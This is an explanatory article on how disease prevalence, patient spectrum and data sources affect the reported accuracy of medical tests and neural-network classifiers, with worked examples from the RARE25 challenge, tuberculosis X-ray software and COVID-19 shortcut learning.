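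Measures that don't depend on prevalence, such as sensitivity and specificity, are the right ones for comparing results from test sets with different proportions of diseased people. According to Klontzas and colleagues, disease prevalence in studies submitted for regulatory approval is commonly about 50%. The PPV from such a study is useless to a screening programme, but the sensitivity and specificity may still apply if the people screened are similar to those in the study.

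However, none of these measures shows how many false positives to expect. A reader can calculate the PPV from the prevalence and either the sensitivity and specificity or the positive likelihood ratio. Balanced accuracy doesn't allow this, because it averages sensitivity and specificity, which affect the PPV very differently when a disease is rare. A test with a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 86 percent has a balanced accuracy of 92.5 percent, and so does a test with those two figures swapped. Among 10,000 people at 0.5 percent prevalence, the first test produces 1,393 false positives and has a PPV of 3.4 percent. The second produces about 100 and has a PPV of 30 percent.

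### AUROC or the precision-recall area?

AUROC loses the same information, and many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve for rare diseases. This curve plots PPV (also called precision) against sensitivity (also called recall) at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. If the scores are random, the expected area is about equal to the prevalence.

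Baygin and colleagues show that lowering prevalence can reduce the AUPRC without changing the AUROC. They drew scores for 100 ill and 100 healthy people from two overlapping bell curves, then copied each healthy score 99 times to lower the prevalence from 50 to 1 percent. The AUROC stayed at 0.866, while the AUPRC fell from 0.884 to 0.354, still far above the roughly 0.01 expected from random scores.

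Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known case for AUPRC in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). The usual argument is that when healthy people vastly outnumber the ill, a large increase in false positives barely raises the false-positive rate, so the ROC curve looks good even though most positive results are wrong. Mihelich and colleagues worked out the range of AUPRC values possible for a given AUROC in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs* (2024), and confirmed that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a high AUPRC when one group is much larger. They conclude that AUPRC is sometimes more informative than AUROC.

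Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, consider this a misunderstanding of the ROC curve's purpose. They simulated three classifiers of different quality 1,000 times each, at ratios of ill to healthy of 1 to 1, 1 to 9 and 1 to 99. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same while its AUPRC changed drastically. At one point on the ROC curve, the PPV was 0.87 at the 1 to 9 ratio and 0.39 at 1 to 99. Anyone who knows the ratio can calculate the PPV from that point, so the ROC curve does not conceal the difference. Subtracting or dividing by the value expected from random scores did not make AUPRCs from different data sets comparable, because prevalence affects each classifier's AUPRC differently.

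McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compared the two areas mathematically. Take each ill person's score in turn as the threshold *t*. Let *f*(*t*) be the false-positive rate at that threshold and *q*(*t*) the share of everyone tested who score above it. Averaging over the ill people then gives

AUROC = 1 − average of *f*(*t*),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) × average of *f*(*t*) / *q*(*t*).

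Apart from the prevalence, AUPRC differs from AUROC in dividing the false positive rate by *q*(*t*), the share of people who score above the threshold *t*. At a strict threshold *q*(*t*) is small, so false positives there lower AUPRC more. Suppose a healthy person ranks just above an ill one. Swapping them improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it improves AUPRC more near the top.

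The choice of measure therefore depends on which errors matter for the task, not on rarity alone. For early cancer screening, McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC because AUPRC gives little weight to low-scoring cases, which are the ones a programme is likely to miss. They recommend AUPRC for tasks such as picking a few promising molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which the disease is more common. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5 and 1 percent, repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved AUPRC helped mainly the higher-prevalence group, and in one version the other group's AUROC fell. The effect was milder on real data sets, and mixed where the groups' prevalences were similar. A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 stating that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source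 for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

Medical researchers still disagree about AUPRC. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025), a study of hospital patients, used it as the main measure because AUROC can be "overly optimistic" when few patients deteriorate. Klontzas and colleagues likewise call AUPRC far more informative at low prevalence. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* (2026) treats it as an essential companion to AUROC, but also recommends reporting the PPV at the threshold clinicians will use. Van Calster and colleagues object that AUPRC ignores true negatives and mixes how well a model separates two groups with how useful its results are.

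For a screening programme, the critics of AUPRC have the stronger argument about comparing classifiers, but its supporters are right that a classifier with a high AUROC can have a very low PPV. AUPRC reflects the rarity of a disease only if the disease is equally rare in the test set. In Baygin and colleagues' balanced set, AUPRC was slightly higher than AUROC and did not show that PPV could be low in screening. Both measures also average over thresholds that no programme would use. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring only the part of the ROC curve with low false-positive rates, although Van Calster and colleagues reply that the tolerable rate depends on prevalence and sensitivity. A PPV at a stated sensitivity and prevalence avoids these problems, and one recent competition used it to rank its entries.

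### The RARE25 challenge

In Barrett's oesophagus, long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower gullet and raises the risk of cancer. People with the condition have regular endoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for neoplasia (early tumours and precancerous tissue). Well under 1 percent of these patients develop cancer each year, so nearly all the tissue the doctor examines is free of neoplasia.

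*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a competition to detect neoplasia in still images from these examinations. The organizers released 3,095 training images from two Dutch hospitals, 158 of them with neoplasia. They kept the test images secret and allowed each team one final entry. Eleven teams from seven countries took part in this last stage.

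The test set contained 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it, a prevalence of 12 percent. To imitate routine surveillance, the organizers also evaluated every entry at a ratio of 100 images without neoplasia to 1 with it. They kept all the images without neoplasia, randomly drew about 232 of those with neoplasia, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The main measure was the median PPV at 90 percent sensitivity across the 1,000 draws.

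The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 neural networks.

| Winning entry | Full test set | Resampled to 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| PPV at 90% sensitivity | 0.320 | 0.035 |

The team's classifier had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full set, but only 3.5 percent of its positive results were correct at the lower prevalence, and no other team did better.

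The false-positive rate behind these figures can be calculated from the first PPV. At 90 percent sensitivity, the entry found about 2,909 of the 3,232 images with neoplasia. If these were 32 percent of its positive results, the other 68 percent were about 6,181 false positives. That is 26.7 percent of the 23,176 images without neoplasia, for a specificity of about 73 percent.

The same specificity explains the second PPV. With only 232 images of neoplasia, the entry finds about 209 of them, while the 6,181 false positives remain. The PPV is then 209 / 6,390, or 3.3 percent, close to the reported 3.5 percent. The gap may come from rounding and from differences between the random draws. The classifier was no worse in the second evaluation, but it had about 30 false positives for each true positive instead of two because there were fewer images of neoplasia to find.

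An AUROC of 0.920 can go with a specificity of only 73 percent because the last few cases are hard to detect. All the teams detected advanced neoplasia, but most missed the faintest examples that Jaspers and colleagues show. Reaching 90 percent sensitivity requires a threshold low enough to include many subtle cases, and more than a quarter of the images without neoplasia also score above it. With 100 images without neoplasia for every image with it, and the same sensitivity, a PPV of 10 percent would require a specificity of about 92 percent, and a PPV of 50 percent about 99 percent.

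The competition also gives a practical example for the debate about AUPRC. The winner came first in about 60 percent of the rounds, whether teams were ranked by PPV at 90 percent sensitivity or by AUROC. When they were ranked by AUPRC, a team from the University of Tokyo came first in 58 percent and a Korean team in 40 percent. This fits McDermott and colleagues' analysis, since AUPRC rewards having few false positives at the top of the ranking, whereas the main measure, PPV at 90 percent sensitivity, depends on how well an entry ranks the hardest tenth of cases.

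The 3.5 percent applies to single images, and an endoscopy can produce many, so it isn't the share of patients with a positive result who have neoplasia. Everyone in the test set also had Barrett's oesophagus, so the false-positive rate could be different in people with a normal gullet. Within those limits, RARE25 shows how much an enriched test set can flatter a classifier's PPV even when every image and every score stays the same. (The winners had adjusted their scores for the expected ratio, but rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores and so can't improve the PPV at a fixed sensitivity. No team tried training on normal images alone.)

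### Resampling the same people

Resampling is informative only for measures that depend on prevalence, but in *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) used it on a measure that doesn't. They collected phone-app recordings of coughs, breathing and speech and trained a neural network to recognize people who had reported a positive COVID-19 test. On a balanced test set of 100 infected and 100 uninfected people, the network had an AUROC of 0.71, a sensitivity of 65 percent and a specificity of 69 percent.

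The team then drew new groups from its test participants, in which 20, 10 and 5 percent were infected. The AUROCs were 0.69, 0.69 and 0.71. Han and colleagues called this "a promising result" that suggested the network could be used for screening in the real world.

The AUROC was expected to stay nearly the same because the infected people were drawn at random from the same pool and every person kept the same score. Drawing fewer of them reduces the number of pairs of one infected and one uninfected person, but not the expected share of pairs in which the infected person scores higher. The small differences between the results are well within their margins of error. A large change would have pointed to a sampling mistake. A useless classifier with an AUROC of 0.5 would have been just as stable.

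With the sensitivity and specificity from the balanced set, the PPV drops from 68 percent when half the people are infected to 10 percent when 5 percent are. Among 1,000 people at the lower prevalence, the network would find about 33 of the 50 infected people and wrongly flag about 295 of the 950 uninfected people.

More recently, Khan, Raza and Faheem (2025) used the same reasoning in *RAVE-HD*. They varied the prevalence of heart disease when evaluating their network and presented its "stable recall" as evidence that it would be reliable in different screening populations. Recall is sensitivity, so adding or removing healthy people cannot affect it.

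Teams can instead calculate the PPV for a range of prevalences and state their assumptions. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, did this for a system that identifies cancer in ultrasound images of thyroid lumps. Their main data set was heavily enriched, with cancer in 71.5 percent of the images. Holding the system's performance on benign and malignant lumps fixed, they calculated a PPV of 94.75 percent at a prevalence of 70 percent and 29.28 percent at a prevalence of 5 percent. They describe these figures as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much one assumption matters, and not as evidence that the system would work elsewhere.

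The unchanged system's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79 on a second data set. Cancer was less common there, at 38 percent, but a change in prevalence alone doesn't alter AUROC, apart from chance variation. Something else must have differed, such as the patients, the images or the way the lumps were marked. A clear drop in AUROC between two real populations is therefore a sign that more than prevalence has changed.

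Han and colleagues drew their resampled groups from the same pool of people, so the groups had roughly the same mix of symptoms at every prevalence. About half of the uninfected people in that pool reported symptoms such as a cough or fever. Specificity was 85 percent among uninfected people without symptoms and only 56 percent among those with them. Sensitivity was 50 percent in infected people without symptoms, though with a wide margin of error, and 67 percent in those with them. In a programme for people who feel well, almost nobody would have symptoms, so the network would probably flag a smaller share of healthy people and miss a larger share of infected people.

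## Why do specificity and sensitivity themselves change in a healthier population?

The calculations so far held sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changed. In practice both often change too, because people with a disease differ from one another, as do people without it. This is called the spectrum effect. For example, Han and colleagues' COVID-19 network wrongly flagged a larger share of uninfected people with symptoms than of uninfected people without symptoms, so its specificity depends on the mix of these two groups in a study.

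Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a test can appear better than it is at ruling a disease in or out unless the study includes a broad enough range of people both with and without the disease. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a protein that some tumours release into the blood, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which uses a dye to look for signs of bacterial infection in white blood cells. Early optimism about both tests gave way to disappointment. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that broader samples, and keeping the test result separate from the final diagnosis, might have prevented this.

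### Specificity as a weighted average

Suppose the people without the target disease fall into several groups, such as healthy people and people with a mimic, a different condition that produces similar findings. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the groups' shares, and Sp₁, Sp₂ and so on are the specificities within them, then

Specificity = *w*₁ × Sp₁ + *w*₂ × Sp₂ + …

A hypothetical classifier gives a negative result to 98 percent of healthy people and 70 percent of people with mimics. In a clinic, half the people without the disease have a mimic, compared with 5 percent in a screening programme. The table shows the results for 1,000 people without the disease in each setting.

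| | Clinic | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 500 | 950 |
| False positives among them | 10 | 19 |
| People with mimics | 500 | 50 |
| False positives among them | 150 | 15 |
| Specificity | 84.0% | 96.6% |

The false-positive rate falls from 16 to 3.4 percent, although the classifier has not changed. In the screening programme, people with mimics make up one in 20 of those without the disease but still account for 15 of the 34 false positives.

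Sensitivity is an average across the different kinds of ill people, weighted by how common each kind is. If a classifier detects 95 percent of advanced cases and 60 percent of early ones, its sensitivity is 88 percent in a clinic where 80 percent of cases are advanced, and 70.5 percent in a screening programme where 30 percent are advanced.

### Higher specificity, lower PPV

Specificity therefore tends to rise in a healthier population, but most positive results become false positives because so few people have the disease. The next table shows this for 10,000 people in each setting, with a prevalence of 30 percent in the clinic and 0.5 percent in screening.

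| | Clinic | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 3,000 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 70.5% |
| True positives | 2,640 | 35 |
| Specificity | 84% | 96.6% |
| False positives | 1,120 | 338 |
| PPV | 70.2% | 9.4% |

Screening produces fewer false positives than the clinic, but almost no true positives. A positive result is stronger evidence of disease in screening, where the positive likelihood ratio is about 21, compared with 5.5 in the clinic. The ratio is nearly four times as high, but the odds of disease before the test are 85 times lower.

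In this example, a health service that took its specificity from the wrong group would misjudge how many false positives to expect. Using the 84 percent measured in clinic patients, it would expect 1,592, almost five times the actual number. Using the 98 percent measured only in healthy people, it would expect 199, about 40 percent too few.

### Tests without mimics are too easy

The most direct evidence comes from studies that keep the diseased group the same and change only the people without the disease. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, did this with chest X-rays and four vision-language models, which are neural networks that compare an image with written descriptions. The tuberculosis score depends on how much better the X-ray matches descriptions of the disease than of its absence. The team compared the same 200 tuberculosis images first with 800 images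 from healthy people and then with 800 from people with other abnormalities, keeping prevalence at 20 percent.

| Model | AUROC against healthy people | AUROC against sick people without tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 |
| OpenCLIP (not a medical model) | 0.602 | 0.527 |

The ranking changed too. MedSigLIP had the highest AUROC against healthy people, but CheXficient did against sick ones.

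In a second collection, from two Vietnamese hospitals, Akhtar and colleagues could compare tuberculosis with specific other diseases. MedSigLIP had an AUROC of 0.918 against people with no findings but only 0.331 against people with pneumonia. It therefore gave a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher tuberculosis score than a randomly chosen tuberculosis image about two-thirds of the time. All three medical models had AUROCs below 0.5 against both pneumonia and lung tumours. The wording of the descriptions may have contributed, since one of the four describing the absence of tuberculosis begins "a normal chest x-ray", which poorly matches a diseased lung. The labels in this collection also record radiologists' impressions, not laboratory proof of infection.

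Tuberculosis screening programs can also mistake other lung diseases for tuberculosis. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* tested three programs on X-rays from people with other lung diseases. Specificity was 71 percent for qXR, 76 percent for INSIGHT CXR and 98 percent for DrAID. qXR flagged 90 percent of people with silicosis, a scarring of the lungs from inhaled dust, and everyone with a lung abscess. The ECG network's lower specificity on recordings of mixed arrhythmias fits the same pattern.

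Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured specificity in two groups of accident patients without a bowel injury, the target condition. In one group, CT scans showed nothing wrong in the abdomen, while everyone in the other group had an injured liver, spleen or kidney.

| Model | Training on this task | Nothing wrong in the abdomen (50 people) | Another organ injured (58 people) |
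|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | none | 84.0% | 32.8% |
| RadDINO | final classification step only | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| CNN Baseline | full | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Transformer | full | 100.0% | 75.9% |
| Team Oxygen | full, several networks combined | 100.0% | 87.9% |

Three of the models would have looked perfect if they had been tested only on the first group. Among people with another injury, RadDINO had about four times as many false positives as Team Oxygen.

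Raythatha and colleagues suggest that models pretrained on varied medical images detect general signs of abnormality, such as free fluid in the abdomen, without identifying the organ involved. They conclude that training on the task makes a model less prone to this error. But much of Team Oxygen's advantage in specificity could come from a stricter threshold, because it found only 40.5 percent of bowel injuries, compared with 78.6 percent for RadDINO, and had a slightly lower AUROC (0.64 versus 0.68). The group with nothing wrong also came from the training data, which may have made the four models that learned from those data look better than they are. That can't explain the 51-percentage-point drop for MedCLIP, which had no such training.

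### Tests on patients alone are too harsh

The same CT study shows how testing on a sample of patients can make the predicted PPV too low. Its main test set contained 42 people with a bowel injury and the 58 with another organ injury, so every specificity from that set was measured on people with mimics. From these results, Raythatha and colleagues projected that MedCLIP and RadDINO would have a PPV of about 3 percent at a prevalence of 2.3 percent. But many accident patients have no abdominal injury. If only a fifth of the people without a bowel injury had another injured organ, RadDINO's specificity would be 90 percent instead of 50, and its PPV would be about 16 percent.

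Many evaluations of software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis include only people with symptoms, or request sputum from people without symptoms only if their X-ray looks suspicious. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, instead estimated accuracy among everyone who came for screening in a Ugandan programme. They recruited people at health centres, markets and transport hubs regardless of symptoms, and 52,835 had an X-ray that the qXR software scored from 0 to 1. People who scored above a threshold, which was 0.1 for most of the study, gave sputum for a genetic test for the bacteria.

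At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, specificity was 94.8 percent. About 83 percent of the participants scored below 0.1, and nearly all of them count as true negatives. If the study had left them out, specificity at the same threshold would have been roughly 70 percent, because the same number of false positives would be divided by a much smaller number of people without tuberculosis.

People who scored below 0.1 did not give sputum, so Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis. Raising the assumed share from 0.1 to 0.3 percent left specificity at 94.8 percent but cut sensitivity from 79.1 to 65.6 percent. The specificity estimate is therefore more reliable than the sensitivity estimate.

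Scars from healed tuberculosis are an important cause of false positives because they can look like active disease. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of these programs, cites a South African comparison in which qXR's specificity was 87.3 percent in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3 percent in people who had. Only 1.4 percent of the Ugandan participants reported an earlier episode. With that share, the South African figures give an overall specificity of 86.6 percent. They would give 67.3 percent in a clinic where 40 percent of the people without active disease had had tuberculosis before. The problem also occurs without neural networks. *Sensitivity and specificity of tuberculosis screening tools in people with diabetes* found that X-ray signs suggestive of tuberculosis had a specificity of 87.6 percent after an earlier episode and 97.2 percent without one.

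Age also affects scores. In Uganda, 26 percent of participants aged 40 or over scored at least 0.1, compared with 9 percent of younger ones, although tuberculosis was about equally common in both groups. Sung and colleagues attribute this difference to other lung conditions, including unrecognized old tuberculosis. A programme for older people would therefore have more false positives, even if every participant felt well.

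### How large is the effect across medical tests?

The broadest evidence comes from 6,909 accuracy studies of many kinds of test, included in 92 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research. The reviews grouped these studies into 552 meta-analyses, each pooling results on similar questions. The comparison left out case-control studies, in which the investigators choose the prevalence.

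Within each meta-analysis, studies fell into four groups by prevalence. The odds that a person with the disease tested positive were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence quarter as in the lowest (95 percent interval 1.37 to 1.58). The odds that a person without the disease tested negative were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). Sensitivity rose and specificity fell from each quarter to the next as prevalence increased.

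The percentage-point change that an odds ratio produces depends on the starting percentage. A specificity of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 0.47 gives 8.9 to 1, or a specificity of 89.9 percent, so the false-positive rate doubles from 5 to about 10 percent.

| Value in the lowest-prevalence quarter | Sensitivity in the highest quarter | Specificity in the highest quarter |
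|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.5% | 65.3% |
| 90% | 93.0% | 80.9% |
| 95% | 96.5% | 89.9% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 97.9% |

The last column, read from right to left, shows the average change to expect when a test moves from a setting where the disease is common to one where it is rare. A specificity of about 90 percent would rise to 95 percent.

These are averages, and individual tests vary widely. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) cites a smaller analysis of 23 meta-analyses with 416 studies. Prevalence was statistically significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity in 8 of the 23. Sensitivity and specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis. In one set of studies on CT scans for blood clots in the lung, sensitivity rose from 69 to 98 percent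 as prevalence rose from 25 to 82 percent, while specificity fell from 97 to 58 percent.

The evidence is less consistent on which measure changes more. The 23 meta-analyses showed no systematic change in sensitivity, but the larger collection did. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, which covered many influences on test accuracy, found that effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

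A different mix of people may explain only part of the change. Studies in high-prevalence clinics would produce the same pattern if they tended to use lower thresholds. A neural network with a locked threshold would not show the part of the effect caused by differences in threshold.

### Why prevalence and accuracy change together

A change in prevalence alone does not change sensitivity or specificity, so when all three differ between populations, something else must be the cause. In *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig divide the possible causes into real differences between groups of people and artefacts of study design.

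Referral can raise prevalence and lower specificity at the same time. Suppose a family doctor sees 10 people with a disease and 1,000 without it, of whom 900 are healthy and 100 have a mimic. The doctor refers 8 of the ill people, 60 of those with a mimic and 45 of the healthy ones to a specialist. Prevalence rises from 1 percent in the doctor's practice to 7 percent at the specialist's clinic, because the doctor did not refer most of the people without the disease. Among people without the disease, the share with a mimic also rises, from 10 to 57 percent. The specificity of the classifier described earlier falls from 95.2 to 82.0 percent, because most of the healthy people, who were the easiest to clear, were not referred. Screening invites people before any such selection.

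An imperfect reference standard can produce the same pattern even when the test itself doesn't change. Suppose the reference standard misses 10 percent of ill people and labels 1 percent of healthy people as ill. The test's true sensitivity is 90 percent and its true specificity is 95 percent, and its errors are unrelated to the reference standard's.

| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
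| Apparent sensitivity | 87.9% | 31.5% |
| Apparent specificity | 91.5% | 95.0% |

At high prevalence, cases that the reference standard misses inflate the apparent false-positive rate, as undiagnosed cases do in a healthy-only test set. At low prevalence, most of the people whom the reference standard labels ill are healthy. The test correctly clears nearly all of them, but the study counts these results as false negatives. Errors in the reference standard may therefore partly explain low sensitivity in a screening study. Leeflang and colleagues list other artefacts, such as excluding people who are hard to classify, which makes a test look better than it is.

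Many diseases also have no natural boundary. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre, so a person at 6.9 does not have diabetes by definition. If the typical measurement error is 0.3, someone with a true value of 6.9 will measure 7.0 or higher about 37 percent of the time, while someone with a true value of 5.5 almost never will. The IDx-DR trial drew a similar line at "more than mild" retinopathy, so people with mild retinopathy counted as not having the disease.

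Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated such a disease, using an approach that Brenner and Gefeller had published in 1997. They kept the line at 7 and lowered the population's average value. Fewer healthy people were close to the line, so specificity rose. Most of those who still had the disease were just above it, so sensitivity fell. Over the range of prevalences they tried, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

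Sensitivity and specificity depended on the distribution of values as well as on prevalence. At a prevalence of 20 percent, sensitivity was 85 percent and specificity 95 percent in a population with one broad hump of values. They were 98 and 99 percent in a population with two separate humps and few people near the line. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that investigators can create the second kind of population by taking cases from a hospital and controls from the community.

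### Severe cases and very healthy controls

A single-gate study admits everyone under one set of criteria, such as all adults with a persistent cough. A two-gate study uses one set of criteria for people with the disease and another for people without it. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2005) discusses how separate criteria can change estimates of accuracy. *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance* found that reports for NICE, the body that advises England's health service, sometimes used the terms instead to mean whether investigators already knew who had the disease.

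Two-gate studies often compare what *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". Severe cases inflate sensitivity, and controls without mimics inflate specificity. A common measure of the combined effect is the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds of a positive result in people without the disease:

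Diagnostic odds ratio = (*s* / (1 − *s*)) × ((1 − *f*) / *f*),

where *s* is sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. In a comparison of 184 accuracy studies from the 1990s, which the radiology review cites, this ratio was three times as high in studies with separate controls as in studies of a clinical population (95 percent interval 2.0 to 4.5).

In a later comparison of 487 studies, the figure was 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies had that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the result is compatible with no inflation. Most of the effect came from a laboratory test for bacterial infection, and the effect was much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol dependence.

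A two-gate study that reports a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent has a diagnostic odds ratio of 171. If that ratio is inflated threefold, and the inflation affects both measures equally, a study of a clinical population would find a sensitivity of about 84 percent and a specificity of about 92 percent. With a factor of 4.9, it would find about 80 and 90 percent.

Comparisons between study designs give mixed results. For one type of antibody test for the chikungunya virus, *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* found a specificity of 99.3 percent in case-control studies and 96.1 percent in the others, more than a fivefold difference in false positives. Sensitivity was 93.1 and 83.2 percent, respectively. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports no material change after leaving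 out four studies with separate controls, but only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59 to 92 percent. Other conditions may also be less likely to trigger a genetic test for the bacteria themselves than a program that looks for shadows on an X-ray.

Two-gate studies remain common in early research on medical AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* describes models developed on clear-cut cases and healthy controls. Researchers can have good reasons to use this design. Rutjes and colleagues accept that an easy comparison can be useful early on, presumably because a test that fails it is not worth pursuing. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, explain that they had to use two gates to evaluate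 hearing tests for children starting school because hearing loss was so rare.

Some studies compare severe hospital cases with healthy controls. The controls may resemble most of the people a screening programme will invite, so the specificity can be nearly right for screening if the investigators did not exclude too many people with minor conditions. The sensitivity is probably too high, because severe cases are unlike the early disease that screening is meant to find.

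### A bias or a property of the test?

Researchers disagree about what to call this variation. "Spectrum bias" is the older term, although Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use it explicitly. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because they regard variation between groups of people as inherent in how tests work. On this view, a test has no single true specificity, and 84 percent in the clinic and 96.6 percent in screening are both correct. They argue that sensitivity and specificity would be independent of prevalence only under rarely met conditions, such as when people either clearly have or clearly lack the disease.

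Those who keep the word "bias" point out that readers usually want to know how a test will perform in a particular group. If a study leads them to expect 98 percent and the programme gets 96.6, the study is misleading, whatever the reason for the gap. Some also defend the textbook view that sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence. They attribute the associations in meta-analyses to differences between the samples. Such differences don't show whether the values would change in a fixed population.

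Much of this dispute is about terminology, since both sides agree that prevalence itself does not cause sensitivity and specificity to change. A specificity measured in an ordinary clinic is a real property of the test among that clinic's patients, and becomes biased only when applied to a different population. Sensitivity and specificity measured on the sickest cases and the healthiest controls are harder to defend, because no clinic or screening programme sees that combination of people.

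Usher-Smith and colleagues warn that recalculating PPV for a new prevalence corrects only part of the difference between two populations. In their invented example, a doctor reads a two-gate study of a test for bacterial infection that reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent. At the 10 percent prevalence in the doctor's own practice, Bayes' theorem gives a PPV of 78 percent. A study of the same test in the general population reports a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent, which give a PPV of 50 percent at the same prevalence.

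## Why does a neural network flag healthy people whose data come from a new source?

Specificity can also fall when the people tested are entirely healthy, with no conditions that mimic the disease, because their data come from a different hospital, scanner or recording situation. Sometimes the network learned during training to recognize the source of an image instead of the disease. In other cases it learned to recognize the disease well enough, but new equipment shifts everyone's scores while the threshold stays the same.

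### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Training favors any pattern that separates positive from negative labels, even if it is unrelated to the disease. Researchers call reliance on such unrelated patterns shortcut learning. Suppose a team collects images of ill people from hospital A and images of healthy people from hospital B, and hospital A's scanner produces slightly sharper images. Sharpness then predicts the label perfectly, and a network can learn it more easily than a faint shadow in a lung. Learning to respond to sharpness reduces the training error, and once that error is close to zero, further training does little to teach the network signs of the disease.

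Most teams hold back a random part of their data from training and test the network on it. Here those images come from the same two hospitals as the training images, so the shortcut works on them too. The table compares a network that recognizes only the hospital with one that detects the disease as accurately as the hypothetical test.

| Test set | Network that recognizes the hospital | Network that recognizes the disease |
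|---|---|---|
| Random split, sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Random split, specificity | 100% | 95% |
| More healthy people from hospital B, specificity | 100% | 95% |
| Healthy people from hospital A, specificity | 0% | 95% |

The useless network scores well on both the random split and a larger healthy-only test set from hospital B. Testing it on healthy people from hospital A reveals the problem, because their images differ from those of the cases only in the absence of disease. Healthy people from a third hospital might all test negative or all test positive, depending on whether their images look more like hospital B's or hospital A's, so a low false-positive rate there is only weak reassurance.

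A network can learn to rely on an image's source even when source and disease are only partly linked. Kleppe, Skrede and colleagues, in *Designing deep learning studies in cancer diagnostics*, describe a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from several hospitals, one of which had far more pneumonia than the others. The network used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, which looked different in each hospital. They also cite skin-cancer classifiers that gave higher scores to photographs containing a surgeon's ink marks or a ruler. Photographing a harmless mole beside a ruler could therefore cause a false positive.

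The split between training and test data can also leak information about individual people. *RawECGNet* (Ben-Moshe, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2023) discusses a comparison of 14 deep-learning detectors of atrial fibrillation, 10 of which were trained and tested on data from the same patients. Measures such as sensitivity and PPV were about 15 percent lower for the same networks when no patient appeared in both sets.

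### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network to find out what it had learned. Like the earlier teams, they took their positive and negative images from separate sources. The negatives came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, and the positives from one of 408 that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites.

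The network did well on held-back images from these two collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a network on the Spanish images. They expected fewer shortcuts because both the positives and the negatives came from hospitals around Valencia, but performance again dropped on images from elsewhere. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the negatives and positives covered different periods.

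The team tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on outside data. Counting as positive only the X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not help either.

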